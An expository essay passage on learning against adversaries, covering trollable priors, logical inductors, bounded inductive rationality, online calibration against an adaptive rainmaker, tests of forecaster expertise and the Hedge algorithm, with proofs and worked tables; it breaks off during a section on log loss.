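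A bookmaker who is also the troll could make money from this. He sells Ann a £1 bet on X for £0.50, shows her five theorems, buys the bet back for about £0.01, then raises her credence and starts again. Skyrms's theorem does not protect her, even though she conditionalizes, because the bookmaker knows which theorems are coming and she does not.

An obvious reply is that Ann should have conditionalized on somebody choosing to show her the theorem, not just on the theorem. If she expected him to show her only evidence against X, she would have little reason to change her mind. This diagnosis seems right, but to apply it she would need a good model of how he chooses, and Demski said that he had not found a satisfactory way to build one.

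### A prior over announcements

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that takes a small step in this direction. The construction starts with a probability distribution μ that gives every sentence positive weight. It draws sentences from μ one after another, throwing out any that contradict the earlier ones by propositional logic alone. Ann's credence in a sentence is the probability that it appears in the resulting infinite list.

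This much was already in a prior of Demski's. Eisenstat's addition was to treat the list as the order in which Ann will be told things. When she sees her seventh proof, she conditionalizes on "the seventh sentence announced is this one", whereas the trollable mathematician conditionalizes only on the sentence being true. The troll's trick now has a limit. However many theorems of the form "X implies T" he has shown her, X could still be the next sentence drawn, with a probability of at least μ(X), and so could its negation. Until one of them is settled,

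$$\mu(X)\ \le\ P(X)\ \le\ 1-\mu(\neg X).$$

Her credences also converge, even for sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. For any sentence X, there is a finite set of sentences so large that X or its negation will almost certainly be drawn before any undecided sentence outside the set. There are only finitely many logical relations among the set's members, so at some point the troll has revealed all of them that he ever will. After that, new theorems can barely change her credence in X. The limit depends on which sentences he eventually announces but not on their order, and it is fully coherent if they include all the theorems of arithmetic.

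The bounds are weak for most sentences. Since the weights add up to 1, at most a hundred sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more. For all the others, the lower bound is below 1%, and the troll may be able to move Ann's probability almost as freely as before for a very long time. Ann also never learns that she is dealing with a troll. After a thousand theorems that all count against X, she still expects the next announcement to come from μ. Eisenstat's prior gives her a fixed and false theory of how people choose what to tell her, and it works because that theory always gives X some chance of being announced next.

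### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave up exact conditionalization and started from a weaker version of the Dutch book condition. They treated a reasoner's credences as prices in a market that opens every day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process outputs theorems.

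A trader is a strategy that looks at the prices each day and decides how many shares to buy or sell. It has to be efficiently computable, which means that working out the strategy for day $n$ takes a time polynomial in $n$. Let $s_i(\phi)$ be the number of shares in sentence $\phi$ that the trader buys on day $i$, negative for a sale, and let $P_i(\phi)$ be the price. If $W$ assigns 1 to true sentences and 0 to false ones, the trader's profit after $n$ days is

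$$V_n(W)=\sum_{i\le n}\sum_{\phi}s_i(\phi)\big[W(\phi)-P_i(\phi)\big].$$

The trader's total profit so far has, on each day, one value for every assignment of truth values that propositional logic and the theorems published by then allow. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

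*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) sketches why such prices converge. Suppose the price of X fell below $0.30 and rose above $0.70 infinitely often. A trader could repeatedly buy one share when the price was low and sell it when the price was high, making at least $0.40 each time and never risking more than $0.30. That would be exploitation, so the price has to settle down, whereas the trolled Ann would lose money to this trader forever.

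The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for every computable process of deduction, whatever order the theorems come in. *Logical Induction* explains that, for any trader, one can find prices at which it does not want to trade. The construction combines more and more traders into a single "supertrader" and sets each day's prices accordingly. This requires trading strategies that vary continuously with prices. Without continuity, a trader could take a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below $0.50, buy it at every price below $0.50 and sell it at every other price, so no price would stop the trading. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must make no trade at some price in between, and the price of such sentences converges to $0.50.

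This condition is much more lenient than the Dutch book condition on any given day. A logical inductor may charge $0.60 for X and $0.60 for "not X" on day 1,000, and a trader may make some money from the mistake. But it cannot keep making such mistakes forever in a way that some efficient trader could detect and profit from. Its prices become coherent only in the limit. The condition also implies things that the static Dutch book condition does not, including forms of calibration. If an efficient program lists theorems one per day, the day-$n$ price of the $n$th theorem approaches $1 as $n$ grows, even if the theorem's proof won't appear for another million years. If the digits of π are as hard to predict as they look, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" approaches $0.10.

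A regret guarantee is similar in that it tolerates early losses and measures the learner against a limited comparator class, which corresponds roughly to the efficient traders. The condition on traders is stricter in one way, because a no-regret learner's total regret may grow without limit, whereas a trader with bounded risk must not make unbounded profits, however slowly. But regret bounds are more useful in practice because they usually give a maximum regret after a set number of rounds, such as ten thousand. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their convergence bounds are poor and call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

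### If nobody can make the trades

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a theory of learning called infra-Bayesianism, objected to this way of judging beliefs in an online exchange with Demski. She asked why an agent should care that traders could exploit it if its environment and goals never allow such trades. In her view, good beliefs matter because they lead to good actions, so requirements on beliefs should come from requirements on actions, such as regret bounds.

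Demski agreed that this made sense and counted it as a weakness of his approach. His main defence was that thinking about Dutch books has been remarkably productive, because one condition about traders implies many properties that people wanted for other reasons, such as convergence and calibration. He also argued that the condition allows for ordinary changes of mind that conditionalization handles badly. Someone may sleep on a problem and wake up with a firmer opinion without having learned any particular proposition. The trader condition allows this without specifying what happened in her head. Kosoy answered that one can describe this as ordinary updating on hidden evidence, namely the results of computations.

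Demski said he would welcome a formal connection between exploitability and practical criteria. Some technical links already exist. For example, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) uses internal "calibration bettors" to prove a regret bound.

Kosoy seems right that a hypothetical trader's profit is not in itself a loss to anyone. But a troll can harm Ann even if she never places a bet. If she has to decide whether to trust a cipher whose security depends on X, someone who controls her credence in X also controls her decision. The trader's profit from buying low and selling high helps detect this problem, but it doesn't measure how much the problem harms her.

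### Hypotheses that have to keep their promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, come closer to what Kosoy asked for, because their condition concerns rewards that the agent actually receives. In each round, the agent faces a set of options, picks one, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option in each round and attaches a number to it, called its promise. The agent is boundedly rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

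- Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have a reason to reject it. The agent has to keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the total reward in those tests must fall short of the total promised by an amount that grows without limit.

Suppose that in each round the agent can choose between a known sum $x$, which varies, and a remote binary digit of π, which pays 0 or 1. One hypothesis always recommends the sum and promises exactly $x$. Another always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 0.5. If the agent cannot predict the digits, both promises hold, so it cannot go on rejecting either hypothesis. Its estimates must rise to at least the larger of the two promises, and it can earn that much only by taking the digit when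 $x$ is below 0.5 and the sum when $x$ is above. More generally, if the agent can efficiently identify an option guaranteed to pay a certain amount in each round, it earns at least that amount on average in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as immunity to schemes for extracting money.

They build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much go broke, but each receives a small allowance, so every hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's estimate eventually gets another chance.

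"Eventually" can be a very long time. One schedule they suggest gives hypothesis $i$ an allowance of $1/(t\,i^2)$ in round $t$. If hypothesis 1 reliably earns 0.5 and hypothesis 10 would reliably earn 0.9, hypothesis 10 needs about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to save enough to outbid hypothesis 1. Replacing $t$ with $\sqrt t$ cuts this to fewer than 700 rounds, but raises the bound on the agent's average overestimate after ten thousand rounds from about 0.002 to 0.033.

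The agent also does well against an opponent who can predict it. Suppose one option always pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first and 0 otherwise. The agent learns to take the 0.5. By the usual calculation its regret is 0.5 per round, because the other option would have paid 1, but no agent running that program could have collected the 1. A randomizing learner can achieve low regret here if the opponent cannot predict its random choices. Oesterheld and colleagues think it odd to make rationality depend on being able to randomize.

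Another of their examples shows that low regret can even be harmful. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent picks option A. Option A pays $1/4+p/2$, and option B always pays $p/4$ more than A. An agent that always picks A earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, while one that always picks B earns 0.25 and has no regret.

The guarantee does not cover hypotheses that need as much computation as the agent itself. If it did, one of them could compute which option the agent was about to take, recommend a different one and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it could never gather the evidence needed to reject the hypothesis. Any agent that meets the condition must therefore use more computation than the hypotheses it is judged against, though the auction needs only slightly more.

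## A forecaster facing outcomes chosen to refute the forecast

A weather forecaster may face an opponent who decides what happens, whereas the troll could only choose which truths Ann saw. Each evening the forecaster announces a probability of rain for the next day, and her opponent, whom game theorists call the rainmaker, decides whether it will rain. He knows her update rule and wants to ruin her calibration, for instance by making it rain on most of the days for which she announced 30%.

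### A Bayesian's certainty about her own calibration

Philip Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster is certain she will be calibrated in the long run. She starts with a prior over all possible weather sequences, and each evening she announces her probability of rain given the weather so far.

Her forecast $p_t$ is her expectation of $y_t$, which is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day, so under her beliefs the error $y_t-p_t$ has mean zero, whatever has happened before. Errors on different days are therefore uncorrelated under her beliefs, and each has a variance of at most 1/4, so their sum over $n$ days has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt n/2$. After 10,000 days with a forecast of 30%, she should typically expect the frequency of rain to be within about half a percentage point of 30%, and the gap to vanish as the number of days grows. Dawid's theorem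 also covers any selection of days that uses only the past, such as every Monday or every day after a storm.

All these probabilities are the forecaster's own. When she kept announcing 0.9 through the drought, she was certain that it would rain on 90% of days, and she gave a hundred dry days in a row a probability of $10^{-100}$. Dawid's theorem implies only that she gives probability zero to the sequences on which she is miscalibrated forever. One of those sequences can still occur, so the drought does not contradict the theorem.

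An opponent who knows a forecaster's deterministic rule can keep her miscalibrated by making it rain exactly when her forecast is below 1/2. Every forecast below 1/2 then misses by more than 1/2 because it rains, and every other forecast misses by at least 1/2 because it stays dry. On days that share a forecast, the errors all have the same sign and cannot cancel, so the calibration error $K_T$ is at least 1/2 for every $T$. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, credit this example to Oakes (1985) and Dawid (1985). Oakes concluded more generally that no deterministic rule is calibrated on every sequence.

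Choosing a different prior doesn't help. Each day the rainmaker produces weather to which the forecaster gave a probability of at most 1/2, so she gave the first $n$ days together a probability of at most $2^{-n}$. If she added this sequence to her prior, her forecasts would change, and the rainmaker would produce a different sequence.

### The Foster–Vohra theorem

In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a randomized forecasting rule whose expected $K_T$ is at most $\varepsilon$ once $T$ is large enough, against every rainmaker who cannot see the current random draw. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected the paper without review because they thought the result could not be true. The technical report came out in 1991, seven years before the article.

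Hart proves the theorem with von Neumann's minimax theorem, using an argument he first gave in 1995. The forecaster restricts herself to a grid of $N$ forecasts, $1/(2N), 3/(2N),\dots,(2N-1)/(2N)$, and the game lasts $T$ days. A strategy is a complete plan for every possible history, and a mixed strategy chooses one of these plans at random. Each player has finitely many strategies, so the minimax theorem applies. If the forecaster could keep the expected $K_T$ at or below some value $v$ against any mixed strategy of the rainmaker that she knew in advance, then she also has a single mixed strategy that keeps it at or below $v$ against all of them.

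So it is enough to show how well she could do if she knew the rainmaker's mixed strategy.

1. Each evening she computes the probability $q_t$ that he will make it rain, given the history, and announces the nearest grid point. It is at most $1/(2N)$ away, so rounding adds at most $1/(2N)$ to $K_T$.
2. The rest of the error is luck. Let $n(d)$ be the number of days on which she announces $d$. On those days $y_t-q_t$ has mean zero given the past and a variance of at most 1/4. The expected absolute value of its sum is therefore at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{E[n(d)]}$.
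3. The $N$ numbers $E[n(d)]$ add up to $T$, and the sum of their square roots is largest when they are equal. Over the whole grid, luck contributes at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{NT}$ in total, or $\tfrac12\sqrt{N/T}$ per day. Once $T\ge N^3$, this is at most $1/(2N)$.
4. Together the two parts give an expected $K_T$ of at most $1/N$. By the minimax theorem, she can guarantee this without knowing the rainmaker's strategy.

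The first three steps are in effect Dawid's theorem for a forecaster who happens to have the right prior. The last step uses randomization instead of the right prior. It goes from "for every rainmaker there is a good reply" to "there is a reply that is good against every rainmaker", which is normally a fallacy. Hart points out that every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children. The step is valid here only because the game is finite and the players may randomize.

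The bound guarantees an expected error of 10% only after a thousand days, and 1% only after a million, or about 2,700 years of daily forecasts. The proof also doesn't produce a usable rule. With ten possible forecasts and two possible outcomes each day for a thousand days, there are $20^{999}$ possible histories before the last day alone.

### A rule that hides the last digit

*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a rule simple enough to run by hand. The grid is now $0, 1/N, 2/N,\dots,1$. For each grid point $x$, the forecaster tracks her average error $e(x)$, which is the frequency of rain on the days when she announced $x$, minus $x$. She sets $e(x) = 0$ if she has never announced $x$.

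- If some grid point has an average error of zero, she announces it.
- Otherwise $e(0)$ is positive and $e(1)$ is negative, because it cannot rain less often than never or more often than always. Somewhere in between there must be two neighbours $x<x'$ with $e(x)>0>e(x')$. She announces $x$ with probability $|e(x')|/(|e(x)|+|e(x')|)$, and $x'$ otherwise.

Suppose the forecaster chooses at random among the forecasts 0, 1/2 and 1. The rainmaker knows her rule, her record and the probability that she will choose each forecast, but he can't see which one she draws. He adapts Dawid's trick by making it rain whenever her expected forecast is below 1/2.

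| Day | Average errors at 0, 1/2, 1 | Probabilities | She announces | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 for certain | 0 | rain |
| 2 | +1, 0, 0 | 1/2 for certain | 1/2 | dry |
| 3 | +1, −1/2, 0 | 1 for certain | 1 | dry |
| 4 | +1, −1/2, −1 | 0 (1/3) or 1/2 (2/3) | 1/2 | rain |
| 5 | +1, 0, −1 | 1/2 for certain | 1/2 | dry |
| 6 | +1, −1/6, −1 | 0 (1/7) or 1/2 (6/7) | 1/2 | rain |
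| 7 | +1, 0, −1 | 1/2 for certain | 1/2 | dry |
| 8 | +1, −1/10, −1 | 0 (1/11) or 1/2 (10/11) | 1/2 | rain |

In this run the coin selects 1/2 on all three occasions, which happens about half the time. Her calibration error after eight days is 2/8 = 0.25, all from the opening days, when she tried 0 and 1. If the two continue this way, the error falls to about 0.004 on average after a thousand days.

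The rule works against every other rainmaker too. Let $n(x)$ be the number of days on which she has announced $x$, and consider the sum of $n(x)\,e(x)^2$ over the grid. When she announces $c$ and the weather turns out to be $y$, this sum changes by

$$2e(c)(y-c)-e(c)^2,$$

plus a remainder whose total grows only like the logarithm of $T$. She chose her probabilities so that the expected value of $e(c)$ is zero. For that reason she can replace $y$ in the first term by any fixed number without changing the expectation, and the midpoint of her two forecasts is the most useful one. It lies within $1/(2N)$ of $c$, so the expected change is at most the expectation of $|e(c)|/N-e(c)^2$, which is never more than $1/(4N^2)$. After $T$ days the sum is therefore at most about $T/(4N^2)$ in expectation. Since $K_T$ is an average of the sizes of the errors, it cannot exceed the square root of their average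 square, so in the long run her expected calibration error is at most $1/(2N)$.

No rule on this grid can do better, because if the rainmaker makes it rain with probability $1/(2N)$ each day, independently of everything else, the right forecast lies halfway between the grid points 0 and $1/N$.

Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, had already found a similar rule that randomizes between two neighbouring forecasts. He remarked that randomizing hides only the forecast's last digit. His proof uses Blackwell's theorem on repeated games in which the payoff is a list of numbers. Here the numbers measure how far the frequency of rain lies above or below the interval around each forecast, and the forecaster drives them all towards zero together.

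### What the coin flip buys

On a fine grid, the rainmaker may know that the forecaster is about to announce either 41% or 42%, and with what probabilities, but not which one she will announce. If he knew which, he would make it rain after one forecast and keep it dry after the other, and her calibration error would again stay near 1/2.

The Foster–Vohra guarantee requires the adversary to choose the outcome before he learns the forecast. Real forecasters usually publish first. This is harmless when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, as with weather, but a company can respond to a published estimate that it will go bankrupt, and a spammer can test a message against a filter's score before sending it. The guarantee does not cover such opponents, however well the forecaster randomizes.

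### Forecasting without a coin

The rainmaker's deterministic strategy relies on $K_T$ treating 0.49 and 0.50 as unrelated forecasts. Suppose the forecaster alternates between them, and it rains whenever she announces 0.49 and stays dry whenever she announces 0.50. Then $K_T$ is 0.505. But if the two forecasts are pooled, it rained on half the days, which is close to her average forecast of 0.495.

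Smooth calibration allows such pooling. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, define the smooth calibration error as

$$\sup_f\sum_{t=1}^{T}f(p_t)(y_t-p_t),$$

where $f$ ranges over functions from forecasts to weights between −1 and 1 with a slope of at most 1. Neighbouring forecasts must receive nearly equal weights. In the example, the smooth error is only 0.0075 per day.

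A deterministic rule can keep this kind of error small. The idea is easiest to see in Vovk's version, defensive forecasting, applied to rain. Sceptic, the gambler who bets against the forecasts, tells the forecaster in advance what stake $S(p)$ he will place on rain at each possible price $p$, with a negative stake for a bet against rain. His profit will be $S(p)(y-p)$, where $y$ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose $S$ is continuous. If $S(p)=0$ for some $p$, the forecaster announces that $p$. Otherwise $S$ is either positive everywhere, and she announces 1, or negative everywhere, and she announces 0. In all three cases, Sceptic makes no profit whether or not it rains.

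To become calibrated, the forecaster invents a Sceptic who would get rich if she were miscalibrated. One such Sceptic stakes an amount $S$, the sum of the forecaster's past errors weighted by how close each past forecast was to the price $p$. With suitable weights, her smoothed error grows no faster than about $\sqrt T$. With equal weights on all past days, $S$ would be her total past error at every price, and her rule could become the copier's, which balanced his errors overall but could be wrong every day.

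Foster and Hart prove a more general version for what they call continuous calibration, which implies smooth calibration and the related notion of weak calibration. They use a fixed-point theorem in place of the three cases. Since the rule is deterministic, the rainmaker may read the forecast before he chooses the weather. But with more than two kinds of weather, the forecaster has to find fixed points, which most computer scientists believe is much harder than the minimax calculations for the randomized rule.

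Smoothing can also hurt the people who use the forecasts. In the example, someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% would carry it on every dry day and get wet on every rainy one. Foster and Hart argue that the choice hardly matters when the forecast is close to the threshold, and that there are good reasons to randomize there. Against a rainmaker, this only shifts the randomizing from the forecaster to the person deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

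Gupta and Ramdas keep the ordinary definition of calibration but let the forecaster announce a narrow interval, such as 40% to 50%. If it rains, her record shows the upper end as the forecast, and if it stays dry, it shows the lower end. This small concession lets her forecast without randomizing. As the ends of her interval, she picks two neighbouring grid points where it has rained more often than forecast at the lower one and less often than forecast at the upper one. A rainy day is then recorded at the upper point and a dry day at the lower point, so either outcome improves her record.

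Her calibration error beyond a fixed tolerance then falls at a rate of $1/T$. Gupta and Ramdas prove that randomized point forecasts cannot do better than $1/\sqrt T$ in general. Their scoring method is lenient, since an interval from 0 to 1 would get a perfect score every day. This seems reasonable for narrow intervals, which resemble the slightly different prices a bookmaker quotes for buying and selling a bet.

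### How fast calibration error can fall

Most papers on rates study $T\cdot K_T$, the total calibration error after $T$ days. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) explains the classical rate. With $m$ grid points, rounding adds up to about $T/m$ to the error and chance adds about $\sqrt{mT}$. A finer grid reduces the rounding term but increases the chance term, because each forecast is used on fewer days and chance averages out less. The total is smallest at $m\approx T^{1/3}$, where it is of order $T^{2/3}$.

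For more than two decades nobody improved the $T^{2/3}$ upper bound, and the best lower bound was the $\sqrt T$ that a rainmaker gets by tossing a fair coin. Qiao and Valiant raised the lower bound to $T^{0.528}$ in 2021. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues improved both bounds in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024). They proved that some forecaster achieves $T^{2/3-\varepsilon}$ for an unspecified $\varepsilon > 0$, and that no forecaster can guarantee better than about $T^{0.54389}$. Their lower bound holds even if the rainmaker must fix the whole sequence in advance.

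Their method replaces forecasting with a board game, adapted from one by Qiao and Valiant. The first player points to an empty cell in a row. The second player may remove any of the minuses to its left and any of the pluses to its right, and then puts a plus or a minus in the cell. The first player wants many signs left at the end, and the second wants few. A plus stands for a forecast at which it has rained too often, and a minus for one at which it has rained too rarely. If it has rained too often on days with a forecast of 60%, and the chance of rain today is 40%, announcing 60% again reduces the surplus, which is why a move on the left can remove pluses on the right. Dagan and colleagues found a way to place signs that removes enough of them to improve on the old rate.

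Their proof relied on the minimax theorem and gave no efficient algorithm. Zhang gave one that runs in time of order $T^{7/2}\log T$. In *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, Dai and Fishelson (2026) simplified the strategy for the board game and obtained the first explicit exponent below 2/3.

| Bound on total calibration error | Result | Value at a million days, ignoring constants |
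|---|---|---|
| Upper, $T^{2/3}$ | Foster and Vohra | 10,000 |
| Upper, $T^{0.66294}$ | Dai and Fishelson | 9,500 |
| Lower, $T^{0.54389}$ | Dagan and colleagues | 1,830 |
| Lower, $T^{0.5}$ | fair coin tosses | 1,000 |

The improvement has little practical value so far, and constant factors could easily outweigh it. But it shows that the old rate came from the method of proof and was not a limit on what forecasters can achieve. The optimal exponent is still unknown.

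The question is settled for smooth calibration, up to a constant factor. Ji and Gu proved that a rainmaker can force an expected smooth error of at least $9\sqrt T/155$, and the known upper bound is also of order $\sqrt T$. Fair coin tosses do not force this much error, because the forecaster can cancel her past errors by shading later forecasts slightly. Their rainmaker instead makes rain more likely when it has already rained more often than she predicted. To cancel this surplus of rainy days, she must forecast well above 1/2 and above even the raised chance of rain, which makes her high forecasts measurably too high. If the surplus still reaches $\sqrt T/3$, he makes it rain every day until the end, so she can never reduce it. He treats a deficit in the same way, with dry days.

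Ji and Gu also cite a deterministic rule by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues whose forecasts over $T$ days are always within a total distance of $2\sqrt T+1$ of a perfectly calibrated sequence. Over a million days, this averages about 0.002 per forecast, much better than the known bounds for ordinary calibration.

### Passing the test without knowing anything

The forecaster in the eight-day run knew nothing about the weather. From the fourth day on, rainy and dry days alternated, she announced 1/2 every time, and her record kept improving. Anyone who noticed the pattern could have predicted every day correctly. Dagan and colleagues give a similar example, in which it rains every day in the first half of the period and never in the second. Forecasting 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is forecasting 100% throughout the first half and 0% throughout the second.

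Foster and Hart admit that their rule does not predict anything. They call it "backcasting" because it only repairs the forecaster's past record. This is a serious objection to calibration as a test of expertise, since a forecaster can be guaranteed a calibrated record without telling people anything about whether it will rain tomorrow.

Other tests have the same problem. Suppose a test uses a finite record of forecasts and outcomes, and an expert who announces the true probabilities will pass it with a probability of at least 95%, whatever process produces the data. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved that someone who knows nothing about the process can then pass with essentially the same probability on every sequence. The argument is the same as Hart's. For each strategy of nature, a forecaster who knows that strategy passes, so by a minimax theorem some randomized forecaster passes against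 all of them.

Olszewski and Sandroni extended this in 2008 to tests without a fixed end date, provided that the decision to reject an expert on a given day depends only on the data and predictions up to that day. Dekel and Feinberg had constructed tests that avoid the problem, in which the expert states a complete theory at the start. But such tests cannot have a deadline, so they are of little use to someone who has to choose a forecaster by a set date.

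### Scores, comparators and subsequences

One reply is to judge forecasters by a scoring rule as well. The Brier score is the average of $(y_t-p_t)^2$, and lower is better. If $\bar y(p)$ is the frequency of rain on the $n(p)$ days with forecast $p$, the score splits into two parts:

$$\frac1T\sum_p n(p)\big(\bar y(p)-p\big)^2+\frac1T\sum_p n(p)\,\bar y(p)\big(1-\bar y(p)\big).$$

A rain forecaster's average squared error is the sum of two parts. The first measures miscalibration, and the second measures how mixed wet and dry days are among days given the same forecast. If wet and dry days alternate, a constant forecast of 1/2 scores 0 + 0.25, whereas a forecaster who knows the pattern scores 0.

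The Brier score exposes an ignorant forecaster if there is a better one to compare her with. No fixed score counts as a pass, because nobody can expect to do better than 0.25 if a fair coin decides the weather. Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* (2022) describes how a forecaster can use a rival's forecasts to beat the rival's Brier score in the long run by the amount of the rival's miscalibration, while being calibrated herself. If the rival announces 90% before each rainy day and 10% before each dry one, she learns the pattern and announces 100% and 0% instead.

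Another reply combines calibration with low regret. Calibration already guarantees low regret against any rule that replaces each number the forecaster announces with another. If it rained on about 30% of the days when she said 30%, no other single number would have earned a noticeably better Brier score on those days. For the same reason, players who respond to calibrated forecasts approach a correlated equilibrium, in which nobody gains by swapping one action for another. But these rules use only her announcements, so they don't include the fixed rule "predict the opposite of today's weather". On alternating weather, a constant forecast of 1/2 has a regret of 0.25 per day against that rule. A forecaster who includes it in her comparator class and uses a no-regret algorithm such as Hedge cannot keep losing to it.

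Perhaps the most direct remedy is to require calibration on many subsequences, which a Bayesian would expect of herself by Dawid's theorem. Suppose it rains only on odd days. A forecaster who always announces 1/2 is badly miscalibrated on odd days and on even days. Suppose she instead runs the two-point rule separately for each group. On odd days she announces 0 and then 1/2, and since it rained both times, she announces 1 from then on. On even days she always announces 0, so all her forecasts are correct after the first two odd days.

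In 2003 Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that a randomized forecaster can be calibrated on every subsequence in a countable list at once, even if the subsequences overlap, as long as the rule for selecting days uses only the past. This weakens the objection that ignorant forecasters can pass calibration tests. If a forecaster has to find the alternating pattern to pass, her forecasts are useful to others even if she began in ignorance. But someone has to choose the list, and an adversary who knows it can produce patterns it does not cover. Researchers on algorithmic fairness similarly ask for calibration within each listed group of people, which gives no specific guarantee to a person who belongs to none of the groups.

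### Are Bayesians overconfident?

In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), the philosopher Gordon Belot argued that theorems about Bayesian success require a kind of arrogance. Applied to calibration, his objection is that a Bayesian must be certain she will be calibrated, even though she would fail on most sequences, in a topological sense. The 1985 counterexample shows that, whatever the weather has been so far, a rainmaker can keep refuting her forecasts until her calibration error exceeds 0.4. The sequences on which her error exceeds 0.4 infinitely often are topologically typical, yet she gives them a total probability of zero.

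Cisewski and colleagues replied in 2018 that this standard of modesty is self-defeating. The weather can also continue from any point with rain every day until the frequency of rain is above 99%, and then with dry days until it is below 1%. Sequences in which the frequency swings like this forever are typical in the same sense. Someone who took typical sequences seriously would therefore have to doubt that the frequency of heads in tosses of a fair coin converges, which does not seem modest.

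This answers the charge reasonably well for a Bayesian who forecasts ordinary weather, but less well for one who faces a rainmaker, because he can compute an atypical sequence that her rule will get wrong. She can still keep her prior and protect her public record by treating her own conditional probabilities as the rival's forecasts in *Calibeating* and announcing a randomized correction of them. Her announced forecasts are then calibrated in the long run even if her prior is badly wrong, provided that the rainmaker cannot see the result of the randomization before he chooses the weather.

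## A learner choosing among experts

A forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing anything about the weather. To have low regret, she must do nearly as well as the best of a given list of experts. An expert is anything, good or bad, that recommends a prediction or an action in each round, such as a rival forecaster, a formula or the constant guess "rain". The learner sees the recommendations, makes her own choice, and then finds out the loss each recommendation would have incurred.

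A learner who follows a single expert in each round has to pick it at random, because an adversary can defeat any deterministic rule he knows. A standard way to do this is Hedge, also called exponential weights, which Hartline traces to Littlestone and Warmuth (1994) and Freund and Schapire (1997).

### The Hedge algorithm

Each expert starts with a weight of 1. If expert $i$ suffers a loss $\ell_t(i)$ between 0 and 1 in round $t$, the learner multiplies its weight by $e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)}$, where $\eta>0$ is the learning rate. In each round she follows an expert at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights:

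$$p_t(i)=\frac{w_t(i)}{\sum_j w_t(j)},\qquad w_t(i)=e^{-\eta\,(\text{total loss of expert } i \text{ before round } t)}.$$

Suppose a weather forecaster has three experts. One always says rain, one always says dry, and the third copies the previous day's weather, starting with dry. With $\eta=\ln 2$, a wrong forecast halves an expert's weight.

| Day | Weights (rain, dry, copier) | Probabilities | Weather | Chance that she is wrong |
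|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | rain | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | rain | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1, 1/4, 1/2 | 4/7, 1/7, 2/7 | dry | 6/7 |

She makes 1.77 mistakes on average over the three days. The best expert, "always rain", makes one, so her expected regret is 0.77.

*Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) calls the low regret of exponential weights perhaps the most fundamental result in online learning. The proof is short. Let there be $N$ experts and $T$ rounds. Let $m_t=\sum_i p_t(i)\ell_t(i)$ be the learner's expected loss in round $t$, $M$ the sum of these losses, and $L^*$ the total loss of the best expert.

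1. In round $t$ the total weight shrinks by the factor $\sum_i p_t(i)e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)}$. Since $e^{-x}\le 1-x+x^2$ for $x\ge 0$, this factor is at most $1-\eta m_t+\eta^2$, which is at most $e^{-\eta m_t+\eta^2}$.
2. The total weight starts at $N$, so at the end it is at most $N e^{-\eta M+\eta^2T}$.
3. It is also at least the final weight of the best expert, $e^{-\eta L^*}$.
4. Comparing the two and taking logarithms gives

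$$M-L^*\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\eta T.$$

The first term accounts for learning slowly and the second for overreacting. They are equal at $\eta=\sqrt{(\ln N)/T}$, where the bound becomes $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$. For 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, the learning rate is about 0.015 and the regret is at most about 303, or 0.03 per round. With a million experts it would be at most about 0.074 per round, because the bound depends only on the logarithm of their number. A more careful estimate in the first step improves the bound to $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$, or about 0.011 per round for 10 experts. This result is from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook, and *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates it.

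The proof assumes nothing about where the losses come from. The adversary may know all of the learner's weights, though not which expert she will draw next. He can hurt her only by giving losses to experts with large weights, and those weights then shrink. The guarantee covers only her regret, and an opponent in a repeated game may benefit from the predictable way her weights shift.

### Bayes' rule as a special case

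If the experts announce probabilities, the learner can score them by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If it rains, an expert who gave rain a probability of 0.5 loses 0.69, and one who gave it 0.1 loses 2.30.

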